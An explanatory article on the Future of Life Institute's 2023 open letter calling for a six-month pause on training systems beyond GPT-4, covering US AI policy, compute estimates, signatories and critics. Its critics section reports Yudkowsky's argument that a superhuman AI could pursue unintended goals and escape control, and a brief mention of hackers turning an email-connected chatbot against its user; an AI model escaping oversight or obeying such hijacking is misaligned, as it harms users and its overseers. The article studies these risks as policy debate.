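# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and its policy recommendations in Washington

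## AI rules in Washington before the letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter dated 22 March that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments, followed on 12 April with seven recommendations, ranging from compulsory audits to standards for AI-generated content. No major laboratory announced a pause. Several of the recommendations appeared over the next months in Senate hearings, company promises and a presidential order, though people still disagree about how much of that was due to FLI.

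Five people founded FLI in 2014: the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark was president when the letter came out; the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* has since listed Aguirre as president and Tegmark as chair. FLI became known for its conferences. After a five-day conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, it drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of short statements on how to develop AI safely and for general benefit. Elon Musk funded its first research grants. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, whose 2021 gift was valued at about $665 million and serves in part as an endowment. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute*, a list of the grant-maker's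 payments to FLI, records between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, FLI takes no money from big technology firms, companies trying to build human-level AI or governments, so it could oppose the AI industry without losing income from it.

Before 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dealt with governments mostly outside Washington. The milestones in its *Our history* include support for the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, California's endorsement of the Asilomar principles in 2018, a letter to the European Commission in 2020 and Tegmark's testimony to the European Parliament in March 2022. None of the entries before the letter involves Congress or a federal agency. The list covers highlights and may omit quieter contacts, but FLI seems to have been fairly new to federal AI policy.

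The letter came when public attention to AI was unusually high. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use through a web page, on 30 November 2022. It released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023, and the letter is dated eight days later.

### What a training run is

A language model such as GPT-4 is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To produce a model, a developer runs a program on enormous quantities of text. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the next prediction. This single long computation is called a training run. The developer can then refine and test the finished model and offer it to users, with each use costing far less than the training run.

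Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into the run. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP in this sense measures a total, as kilometres do, and not a speed. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter and each fragment of training text: two to make the guess and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and went through about 300 billion fragments, so

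6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute published an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, who put it at about 70 times the amount used for GPT-3. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need around 7,000 years to do that many, and 25,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

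These quantities explain why people who wanted to regulate AI in 2023 focused on training. Few organisations could assemble thousands of specialised chips and run them for months, and models trained with more compute could generally do more. The relation between compute and capability is loose because algorithms improve, so a fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model one year than it could the year before.

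A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. "General-purpose" excludes programs that do only one task, such as reading X-rays. The models that qualify change over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but would fall far short now, so a law that covers "frontier models" has to define them by something an official can check, such as compute or test results.

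### What the federal government had in place

In March 2023, a company about to release a new language model could consult two voluntary documents. If it dealt in advanced chips, it also had to follow one binding rule on exports.

The more practical of the voluntary documents was the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST (2025). NIST spent 18 months on the text, received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, eight weeks before the date on FLI's letter.

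The framework divides risk management into four functions. An organisation should *govern* by deciding who is responsible for AI risks and under what internal policies. It should *map* what people will use a system for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Then it should *measure* those risks with tests and monitoring, and *manage* them by deciding which to deal with first and how. A bank could apply the framework to a program that screens loan applications, or a laboratory could use it for a chatbot.

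An organisation faces no penalty for ignoring the NIST framework, and following it doesn't guarantee much. The Future of Life Institute objected in its April paper that a company could work through the procedure and then "accept" the risks it had found. That reading is fair, because the framework lists acceptance as a response to risk, along with mitigation, transfer and avoidance, and NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk it would tolerate. A bank can sensibly accept a risk to its own money, but FLI was concerned about risks to other people, who have no part in the decision. The framework has remained voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a supplement on generative AI from July 2024 and a revision of version 1.0 under way in 2026.

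The White House had issued the other voluntary document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, on 4 October 2022. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), presented it as part of an effort to hold large technology companies to account. The Blueprint contains five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives to automated decisions. It addressed systems that already helped decide who got a job, a flat or medical treatment.

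The Blueprint had no legal force. *About this Document*, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, includes a disclaimer describing it as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint does not require the public or federal agencies to comply, and it gives nobody a right to enforce in court. On the day it appeared, the Axios reporters McGill and Fried (2022) called federal regulation of AI "minimal or nonexistent" in *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field*.

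Only the chip controls were legally binding. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that polices sensitive exports, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 13 October, though its first provisions had taken effect on 7 October. An exporter who sells the listed goods to the listed destinations without a licence breaks the law. But the controls concerned who abroad could obtain the hardware, and did not limit how many of the same chips a company in California could buy or what it could train on them.

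None of these measures covered the letter's subject, an American company training a larger model in the United States. No federal agency was responsible for regulating AI as such, and no statute required anyone to examine a general-purpose model before its release. OpenAI voluntarily had outside experts it selected probe GPT-4 before launch. The Future of Life Institute contrasted the American situation with that of the European Union, whose draft AI Act already provided for checks on "high-risk" systems before they went on the market.

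AI companies were already subject to the law when the letter appeared. The Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive or unfair business practices whatever technology a firm used, civil rights law covered employers who discriminated by algorithm, and the Food and Drug Administration reviewed software that makers sold as a medical device. These laws apply to particular uses or injuries, but a model that can write code, draft contracts and answer questions about chemistry has no single use to regulate. Under most of these laws, regulators act after harm has occurred.

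### How a proposal takes effect

FLI's recommendations could become reality through several instruments, and they differ in whom they bind and how long they last.

A *statute* is the strongest kind of federal rule. The House and the Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A statute can create an agency, set penalties and give people a right to sue, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce.

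An *executive order* is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote, so a president can issue one within months, and any later president can cancel it. The president can use it to exercise only those powers over private companies that Congress has already granted by statute. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 addressed AI well before the letter, but it dealt with the government's own use of the technology.

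An *agency rule* binds private parties if a statute gives the agency authority over the matter. Normally the agency publishes a draft, collects comments and then issues a final version, which can take years and often ends in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the chip controls faster, as an "interim final rule" that took effect first and received comments over the following winter.

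A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by companies. It can be ready in weeks because it requires no legislation, and the companies have a large say in the wording. The government has no direct way to enforce it. At most, the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise as deception of consumers.

From these instruments, and from the stages before them in Congress, comes a scale of five steps for following a proposal through Washington.

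| Step of uptake | What has happened | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in a hearing | A witness or a member of Congress has argued for the idea before a committee | Nobody |
| Written into a bill | A member has introduced legal text that contains it | Nobody |
| Accepted voluntarily by companies | Developers have publicly promised to do it | The companies that promised, through their reputation more than through law |
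| Ordered by the executive | The president has signed an order, or an agency has issued a rule | Federal agencies, and private firms where an existing statute allows it |
| Enacted as law | Congress has passed a statute and the president has signed it | Everyone the statute covers |

A proposal can go through these steps out of order. Companies may promise something that no member of Congress has put in a bill, and an executive order can move an idea to the fourth step, but the next president can drop it.

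The scale also records the form of a measure but not its strength, which makes NIST's framework hard to place. Congress directed NIST by statute to write the framework, which seems to put it on the top step. But the statute imposed a duty only on NIST, and companies remained free to ignore the framework. A proposal may be much weaker by the time it reaches a high step, so it helps to check who it now requires to do what.

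In January 2023, NIST announced plans for a Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center to help organisations apply its framework. The center opened on 30 March, eight days after the date on the letter, but because the plan came first, the timing does not show that NIST was responding to public alarm.

After the letter, three federal events matter for nearly every one of FLI's proposals:

- **21 July 2023.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. Eight more companies joined them in September.
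- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, which gave tasks to agencies across the government and placed some reporting duties on developers.
- **20 January 2025.** President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders.

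## What the March 2023 letter asked for

### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is roughly 600 words long, and nearly half of them come before the demand for a pause. FLI started from the premise that AI laboratories had in recent months entered an "out-of-control race" to build and release systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It cited one of its own Asilomar principles, that planning for advanced AI should be in proportion to the change it could bring, and complained that no such planning was happening.

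FLI cited a dozen works as evidence of danger, ranging from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models to a report by Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Bender objected to the letter almost at once. For the claim that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", FLI relied on two papers about GPT-4. OpenAI wrote one and researchers at Microsoft, its main investor, wrote the other, so neither was a disinterested assessment.

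FLI then asked four rhetorical questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate all jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we create nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? FLI added that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. The questions move from harms already visible in 2023 to speculative ones. The pause fits the later questions better, because GPT-4 could already write propaganda and do parts of some office jobs, and FLI was not asking OpenAI to withdraw it.

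FLI then stated in bold a general rule that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. To support its call, FLI cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their compute. FLI replied, "That point is now", although OpenAI had spoken of slower growth and FLI wanted a temporary halt.

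The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". These conditions respond to the letter's premise that laboratories are in a race. A laboratory that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and it has little reason to trust a promise it cannot check. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 31 March, states that the companies would probably like a pause but felt pressure to keep going. It does not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The Fortune journalist Kahn (2023) had already noted that gap on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and added that FLI had not defined "powerful".

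FLI wrote that if the laboratories could not agree quickly on a pause, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". It did not say which governments should act or what legal powers they should use. In the United States, a moratorium would probably have needed a new statute, because no federal agency had authority over training runs.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and a very high one for a technology that FLI had just described as beyond anyone's understanding. FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" for it in a footnote, but cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles say only that systems should pose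 no *unreasonable* safety risk, which is a much weaker test. Cars pass it although people die in them every day, but nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that a car is safe.

Taken literally, the letter asked for two different things, a pause of at least six months and a halt on stronger systems until a condition was met, which might take many years. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute accepted that the wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that a pause would channel political will towards them.

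The list of reforms is the part of the letter that lasted longest in Washington. FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers on seven things:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking, both to tell real media from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
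- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

FLI turned much of this list into its policy paper three weeks later. No item on the list depends on a pause, so a company or a senator could reject the pause and still take up the rest.

The proposed pause would not have affected most of the AI industry. FLI wrote that it wanted a step back from ever-larger models with unpredictable abilities, not a pause on AI development in general, and it urged researchers to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. It added in the FAQ that companies could keep selling products already on the market and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". Under the pause, a hospital could keep using software that reads scans, OpenAI could keep refining GPT-4 and connecting it to other programs,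 and OpenAI's competitors could train models up to GPT-4's level.

FLI said society had held back technologies before, citing human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more dangerous in order to study it. In its FAQ, it also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted certain genetic experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

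### Authors and signatures

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. They consulted AI experts, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, as well as the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. According to FLI, the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study by two MIT students, reports that FLI approached researchers personally and collected hundreds of expert signatures before publication.

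FLI had meant to embargo the text until it was ready, but someone shared it on social media early, while the signature form was open and FLI had little vetting in place. Pranksters or opponents then added the names of people who had never signed. FLI admitted that some names were false and called the additions malicious, but did not list them. By 31 March it said it had improved its checks, and it vouched only for the names "on top of the list".

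The prominent signatories gave the letter much of its force. Besides Bengio and Russell, they included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. The selection of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute printed on 5 May includes three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, but nobody who worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, was a co-founder of the institute.

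Published signature totals differ, mostly because they come from different dates. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. The count passed 20,000 in April, and the Future of Life Institute gave 27,565 on 5 May. The letter's web page showed 31,810 in August 2026.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, nearly double FLI's own count for early May. They gave no explanation. They may have counted everyone who filled in the form, while FLI displayed only the names it had processed, but this is a guess. FLI's published count is safer to use.

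### Why people signed

The people who signed the letter did not necessarily believe in a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly every early signatory from MIT, who were more likely to answer a fellow member of the university. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They talked with 21 people, and the rest answered written forms. The respondents worked on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

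The study was a university course project and was not peer reviewed. About three quarters of the people contacted did not take part, those who did were self-selected, and MIT is over-represented. The authors acknowledge these limits. The results therefore cannot show what share of all signatories held a given view, but they do show how widely two signatories' views could differ.

Almost none of the 37 signatories interviewed had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, said he doubted that any signatory really expected one. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Others liked the idea of a pause, but none of those interviewed was confident it would happen.

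The signatories mostly wanted to be heard. Some were addressing developers. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner hoped the letter would give "some cover" to companies that wanted to be cautious but feared falling behind. Others wanted to reach regulators. The roboticist Alan Winfield said that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Many wanted the public to notice. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and proposed rules, even if the moratorium failed.

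Their worries also differed from FLI's. Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. They talked about convincing falsehoods, voice-cloning fraud, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few large companies, and most brought up jobs. A few shared the existential concern. The software researcher James Koppel argued that a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. They agreed on little about policy except that AI could not be left to the market alone.

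Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, described his own aim in similar terms in an interview with the news site Semafor on 22 September, six months after the date on the letter (Albergotti 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). Tegmark said that people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being called Luddites if they spoke up. His "key goal" was to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down. He said he had never expected an immediate pause, and he counted the letter a success because senators had begun to hold hearings and people far from the field had begun to join the discussion.

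Once the demand for a pause had failed, Tegmark had an obvious reason to say that he had wanted something else all along. FLI's FAQ of 31 March, written before the outcome was known, describes the "central hope" as the racing companies pausing to coordinate. But it also presents the pause as a way to build political will, and the signatories who doubted that a pause would come told Struckman and Kupiec so in April and May, well before Tegmark spoke to Semafor. FLI probably wanted a pause, thought it unlikely, and expected the demand to be useful anyway.

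The letter asked laboratories to stop first and write safety standards during the pause. By September Tegmark had also reversed this order. He told Albergotti that governments should set the standards first, much as they do for medicines, and that pauses would follow whenever a company could not yet show that its system was safe.

### Which training runs a pause would have stopped

Applying the letter's demand would have required a test for "more powerful than GPT-4". Nobody can measure what a model can do before training it, so a rule about training needs a quantity that developers know in advance. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested compute, which it said most researchers regarded as a good proxy for power, and proposed that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold.

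Epoch AI, whose early estimate FLI used, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It multiplied the number of chips, which it lists as 25,000, by their speed and the length of the run. Chips spend part of any run waiting for data or for one another, so outsiders have to guess the sustained speed, and if the guess is 20% too high, so is the total. Epoch AI rates the estimate "low-precision".

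If every laboratory had agreed on 22 March 2023 to take no training run past 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP before 22 September, which of them would have had to stop a run?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an MIT event by video link on 13 April that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The published letter does not mention GPT-5. In June he repeated that training had not begun and that much preparation remained, according to Tech Newsday's *No GPT-5 yet, Altman says* (2023). If he was telling the truth, OpenAI, whose work had prompted the letter, could have joined the pause with little disruption to its plans.

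Google had more to lose from a pause. Google (2023) announced at its developer conference on 10 May that Gemini, its next-generation model, was "still in training". It released the first Gemini models in December. Epoch estimates that training the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. Google did not say in May which size it was training, but a run that large for a December release very probably overlapped with the six months the letter asked for.

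The effect on Google's Ultra run would have depended on the wording of the rule. Under a cap on the running total of compute, Google could have continued the run until it was 42% complete (2.1 divided by 5.0) and then waited. The letter was stricter because it asked laboratories to stop training any system *more powerful* than GPT-4, which would cover a run from its first day if the developer meant to go beyond GPT-4. In either case Google could have resumed on 22 September, so Gemini would have arrived up to six months later than it did.

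The other large models of the period are either below the threshold or too close to it to classify. Developers seldom publish the start and end dates of training runs, so the table uses release dates as a rough guide.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 | Under a cap of 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times | Stopped |
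| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 times | Too close to tell |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.48 times | Allowed |
| Titan | Amazon | September 2023 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.23 times | Allowed |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.18 times | Allowed |

GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4, is the difficult case. OpenAI has not published its compute, so Epoch AI inferred it from test scores by fitting a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reading off the value for Turbo. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a gap of 5% is too small to be meaningful. OpenAI also has not explained how much of Turbo came from a new training run and how much from reworking GPT-4,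 which FLI would have allowed.

The 33 models that Epoch identified at or above 10²⁵ FLOP do not include Google's PaLM 2, released in May, or Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, both released in July. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted more than 40 models released in 2023 that took over 10²³ FLOP to train. As far as the estimates can show, a cap at GPT-4's level would clearly have stopped only one of them. Some models released early in 2024 may also have begun training in the window. Epoch puts two of these, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, under the cap at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, but it inferred both figures from test scores, so either model could be above it.

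The answer also depends on where the limit is set. If GPT-4 took half as much compute as Epoch estimates, Inflection-2 would be right at the limit. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped no known training run in 2023.

A "verifiable" pause would also have been hard to achieve at the time. OpenAI kept GPT-4's compute secret, so the other laboratories did not know the exact number they were supposed to stay under. Epoch could estimate Gemini's total only after Google had released the model. An inspector policing the cap in May would have needed access to Google's records or data centres, and no one had proposed how to arrange that.

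A limit fixed at GPT-4's level would also have become outdated quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated in December 2025 that one site could complete more than twenty training runs of GPT-4's size in a month.

### What the laboratories did in those six months

None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety, and referred him to an earlier company blog post. Google went ahead with Gemini, merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, and presented more than 25 products and features built on PaLM 2.

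OpenAI held off on a larger training run, which was close to what FLI had asked of it, but Altman never presented this as a response to the letter. At MIT he criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance", and The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him as adding that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" whose safety problems FLI had left out. He had a point, since FLI had exempted work on existing models. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reported that he also said the age of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its systems in other ways. The limit on size did not last. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about three times as much compute as GPT-4.

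Altman's statement was public, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it, and it did not commit the company to anything. Other companies kept entering the field. In July Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI. Nine days later seven developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, but none promised to limit the size of a training run.

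## Objections to the pause and the replies to them

Critics of the pause disagreed with one another at least as much as with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Some thought FLI had exaggerated what AI could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought FLI had seriously understated the danger. Some objections to the letter are therefore reasons to drop the pause, others to make it far longer, and others to regulate something other than training.

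### Present harms and hype

FLI had cited as evidence the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors. They replied on 31 March in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), a research organisation that Gebru founded. They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including provenance and watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed them in 2021. But they thought FLI had buried these ideas under "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. Meanwhile, they wrote, companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and a few firms were gathering power.

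Their best argument is that people who think of a chatbot as a mind with its own intentions will blame it for harm, although a company chose its training data and decided to release it. These critics wanted regulation that makes developers disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products produce. They also rejected the idea that AI development is a race in which "our only choice is how fast to run". A pause would slow development, but they wanted the people AI affects, such as artists and gig workers, to have a say in its direction.

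Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, responded to FLI's rhetorical questions with a present-day version of each worry. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argued that propagandists were never short of text and that the hard part is getting people to see it. They worried more about ordinary users trusting fluent mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who were paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. On loss of control, they pointed to hackers, who could turn a chatbot with access to someone's email against that person without any advance in the model.

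Narayanan and Kapoor described the letter as "criti-hype", criticism that repeats its target's boasts. FLI had taken the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive" from OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4, which relied on exams designed for people. A high mark in a bar exam is weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's work. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that alarm about AI's extraordinary powers gave companies an excuse for secrecy.

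The criticism of FLI's evidence holds, since neither source for the "human-competitive" claim was disinterested. The DAIR Institute's reply overstates its case in saying that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". FLI asked for liability and for ways to tell real media from synthetic, and most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about fraud, falsehoods, jobs and the power of large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a pause does nothing about models already in use. That limits what a pause can achieve, but it is a reason to oppose one only if campaigning for it draws effort away from other measures. Both replies assert that it does, without giving evidence.

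Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI is ill-suited to containment. A compressed 4-gigabyte model, in the same class as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air, and nobody can recall a file from thousands of laptops. This is a good argument against trying to contain existing models, but a weaker one against pausing the largest training runs, which still needed thousands of specialised chips in one place. If today's strongest model will run on a laptop in a few years, the last chance to control a model like it may be before anyone trains it.

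### Six months against thirty years

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to the letter in an essay for TIME on 29 March 2023. He thought a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and respected those who had signed, but he objected that the letter asked for too little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He argued that such a system would pursue whatever goals its training happened to produce, and that nobody knew how to make it care about human beings. Nobody could calculate in advance how capable a system had to be to become dangerous, so a laboratory might pass that level without noticing. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of such a system would leave no one alive to learn from it.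 Yudkowsky noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long, or 30 years, compared with the six months of FLI's pause.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, without exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters and track every specialised chip sold. They would also cap the compute of any training run and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the countries in it should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In notes he added over the next two days, he denied proposing a nuclear first strike. He meant that the countries in the agreement should not back down if the other country threatened one, and he did not expect any government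 to adopt the plan.

FLI had more or less conceded Yudkowsky's point about time, since its own condition of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" sets no date. Six months was enough to begin talks about standards, but no one had a plan for making superhuman AI safe in that period. The letter asked for far too little if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, but even if he is wrong, fraud, economic disruption and uncertainty can still be reasons for a short pause.

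In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, readers argued over the proposed airstrikes. One reasoned that someone who puts the chance of doom at 99% might accept a much greater risk of nuclear war, but that at less than 20%, which he took to be the view of most AI experts, the plan was "absolutely insane". Yet even a 20% chance that everybody dies would justify running a large risk of something less final. Whether a strike on a nuclear power would start a war and whether the ban would work matter as much as the odds of doom. Another reader cited Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a wider war. A third pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

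### Who would stop, and who would make them

Bill Gates questioned whether a pause was practical. "I don't really understand who they're saying could stop," he told Reuters, in remarks reprinted in Fox Business' *Bill Gates weighs in on proposed AI pause*, and he asked whether every country in the world would agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the letter lacked technical detail on "where we need the pause", according to iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI CEO Quashes GPT-5 Release Rumours* (2023). Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots" with no sympathy for OpenAI's position, also found the letter unclear and could not tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported.

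Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the fullest case against a pause in a public conversation, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun had a personal reason to speak up because someone had signed his name to the letter without his consent. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions this false signature among others.

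Ng did not think competing laboratories would slow down voluntarily, so governments would have to impose a pause. He thought it would be "terrible innovation policy" for them to hold back a technology they did not fully understand. He also argued that a delay would hurt users, because a model better than GPT-4 would improve every tutoring or health-care product built on it. If human-level AI was perhaps 50 years away, he saw little use in stopping for the first six months. He preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding, most of which FLI had also requested.

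LeCun objected to regulating research at all. He accepted rules for products that endanger the public, like those for drugs, cars and aircraft, but thought that delaying research would only deprive people of knowledge they could use to make AI safer. Car makers added seat belts and better brakes after cars existed, and he thought it was too early to design safeguards for a superhuman machine that nobody could yet describe. He compared calls for a halt to the resistance of the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire to the printing press.

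Later in the same conversation, LeCun weakened his own case by saying that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 and its successors was product development, not research. If so, the letter was aimed at something he was willing to regulate, and he disagreed with FLI only about whether to intervene before or after release. He preferred to wait until a small trial showed real harm and then withdraw the product. That works for a car with bad brakes because the maker can recall it. Ng thought it would work for AI too, because a government can order a company to switch off its servers. But this works only if the model is on those servers alone. If a company has published the model or a thief has copied it, regulators face Narayanan and Kapoor's laptop problem again.

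Critics fairly complained that FLI had not defined its terms, but a compute threshold would fix that. Ng and Gates raised a stronger objection about enforcement. FLI proposed no inspector and no penalty, and the voluntary pause failed as Ng expected. Whether a government pause would be harmful, as Ng also claimed, depends on how much good six more months of progress would do and how dangerous the next models are. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger would gladly accept a six-month delay in benefits such as better tutoring software.

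### Rivals who carry on

Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes Daniel Petre, a technology investor, who asked, if the large American companies did stop, "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" The article also reports the view of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to large technology firms, that the United States should speed up.

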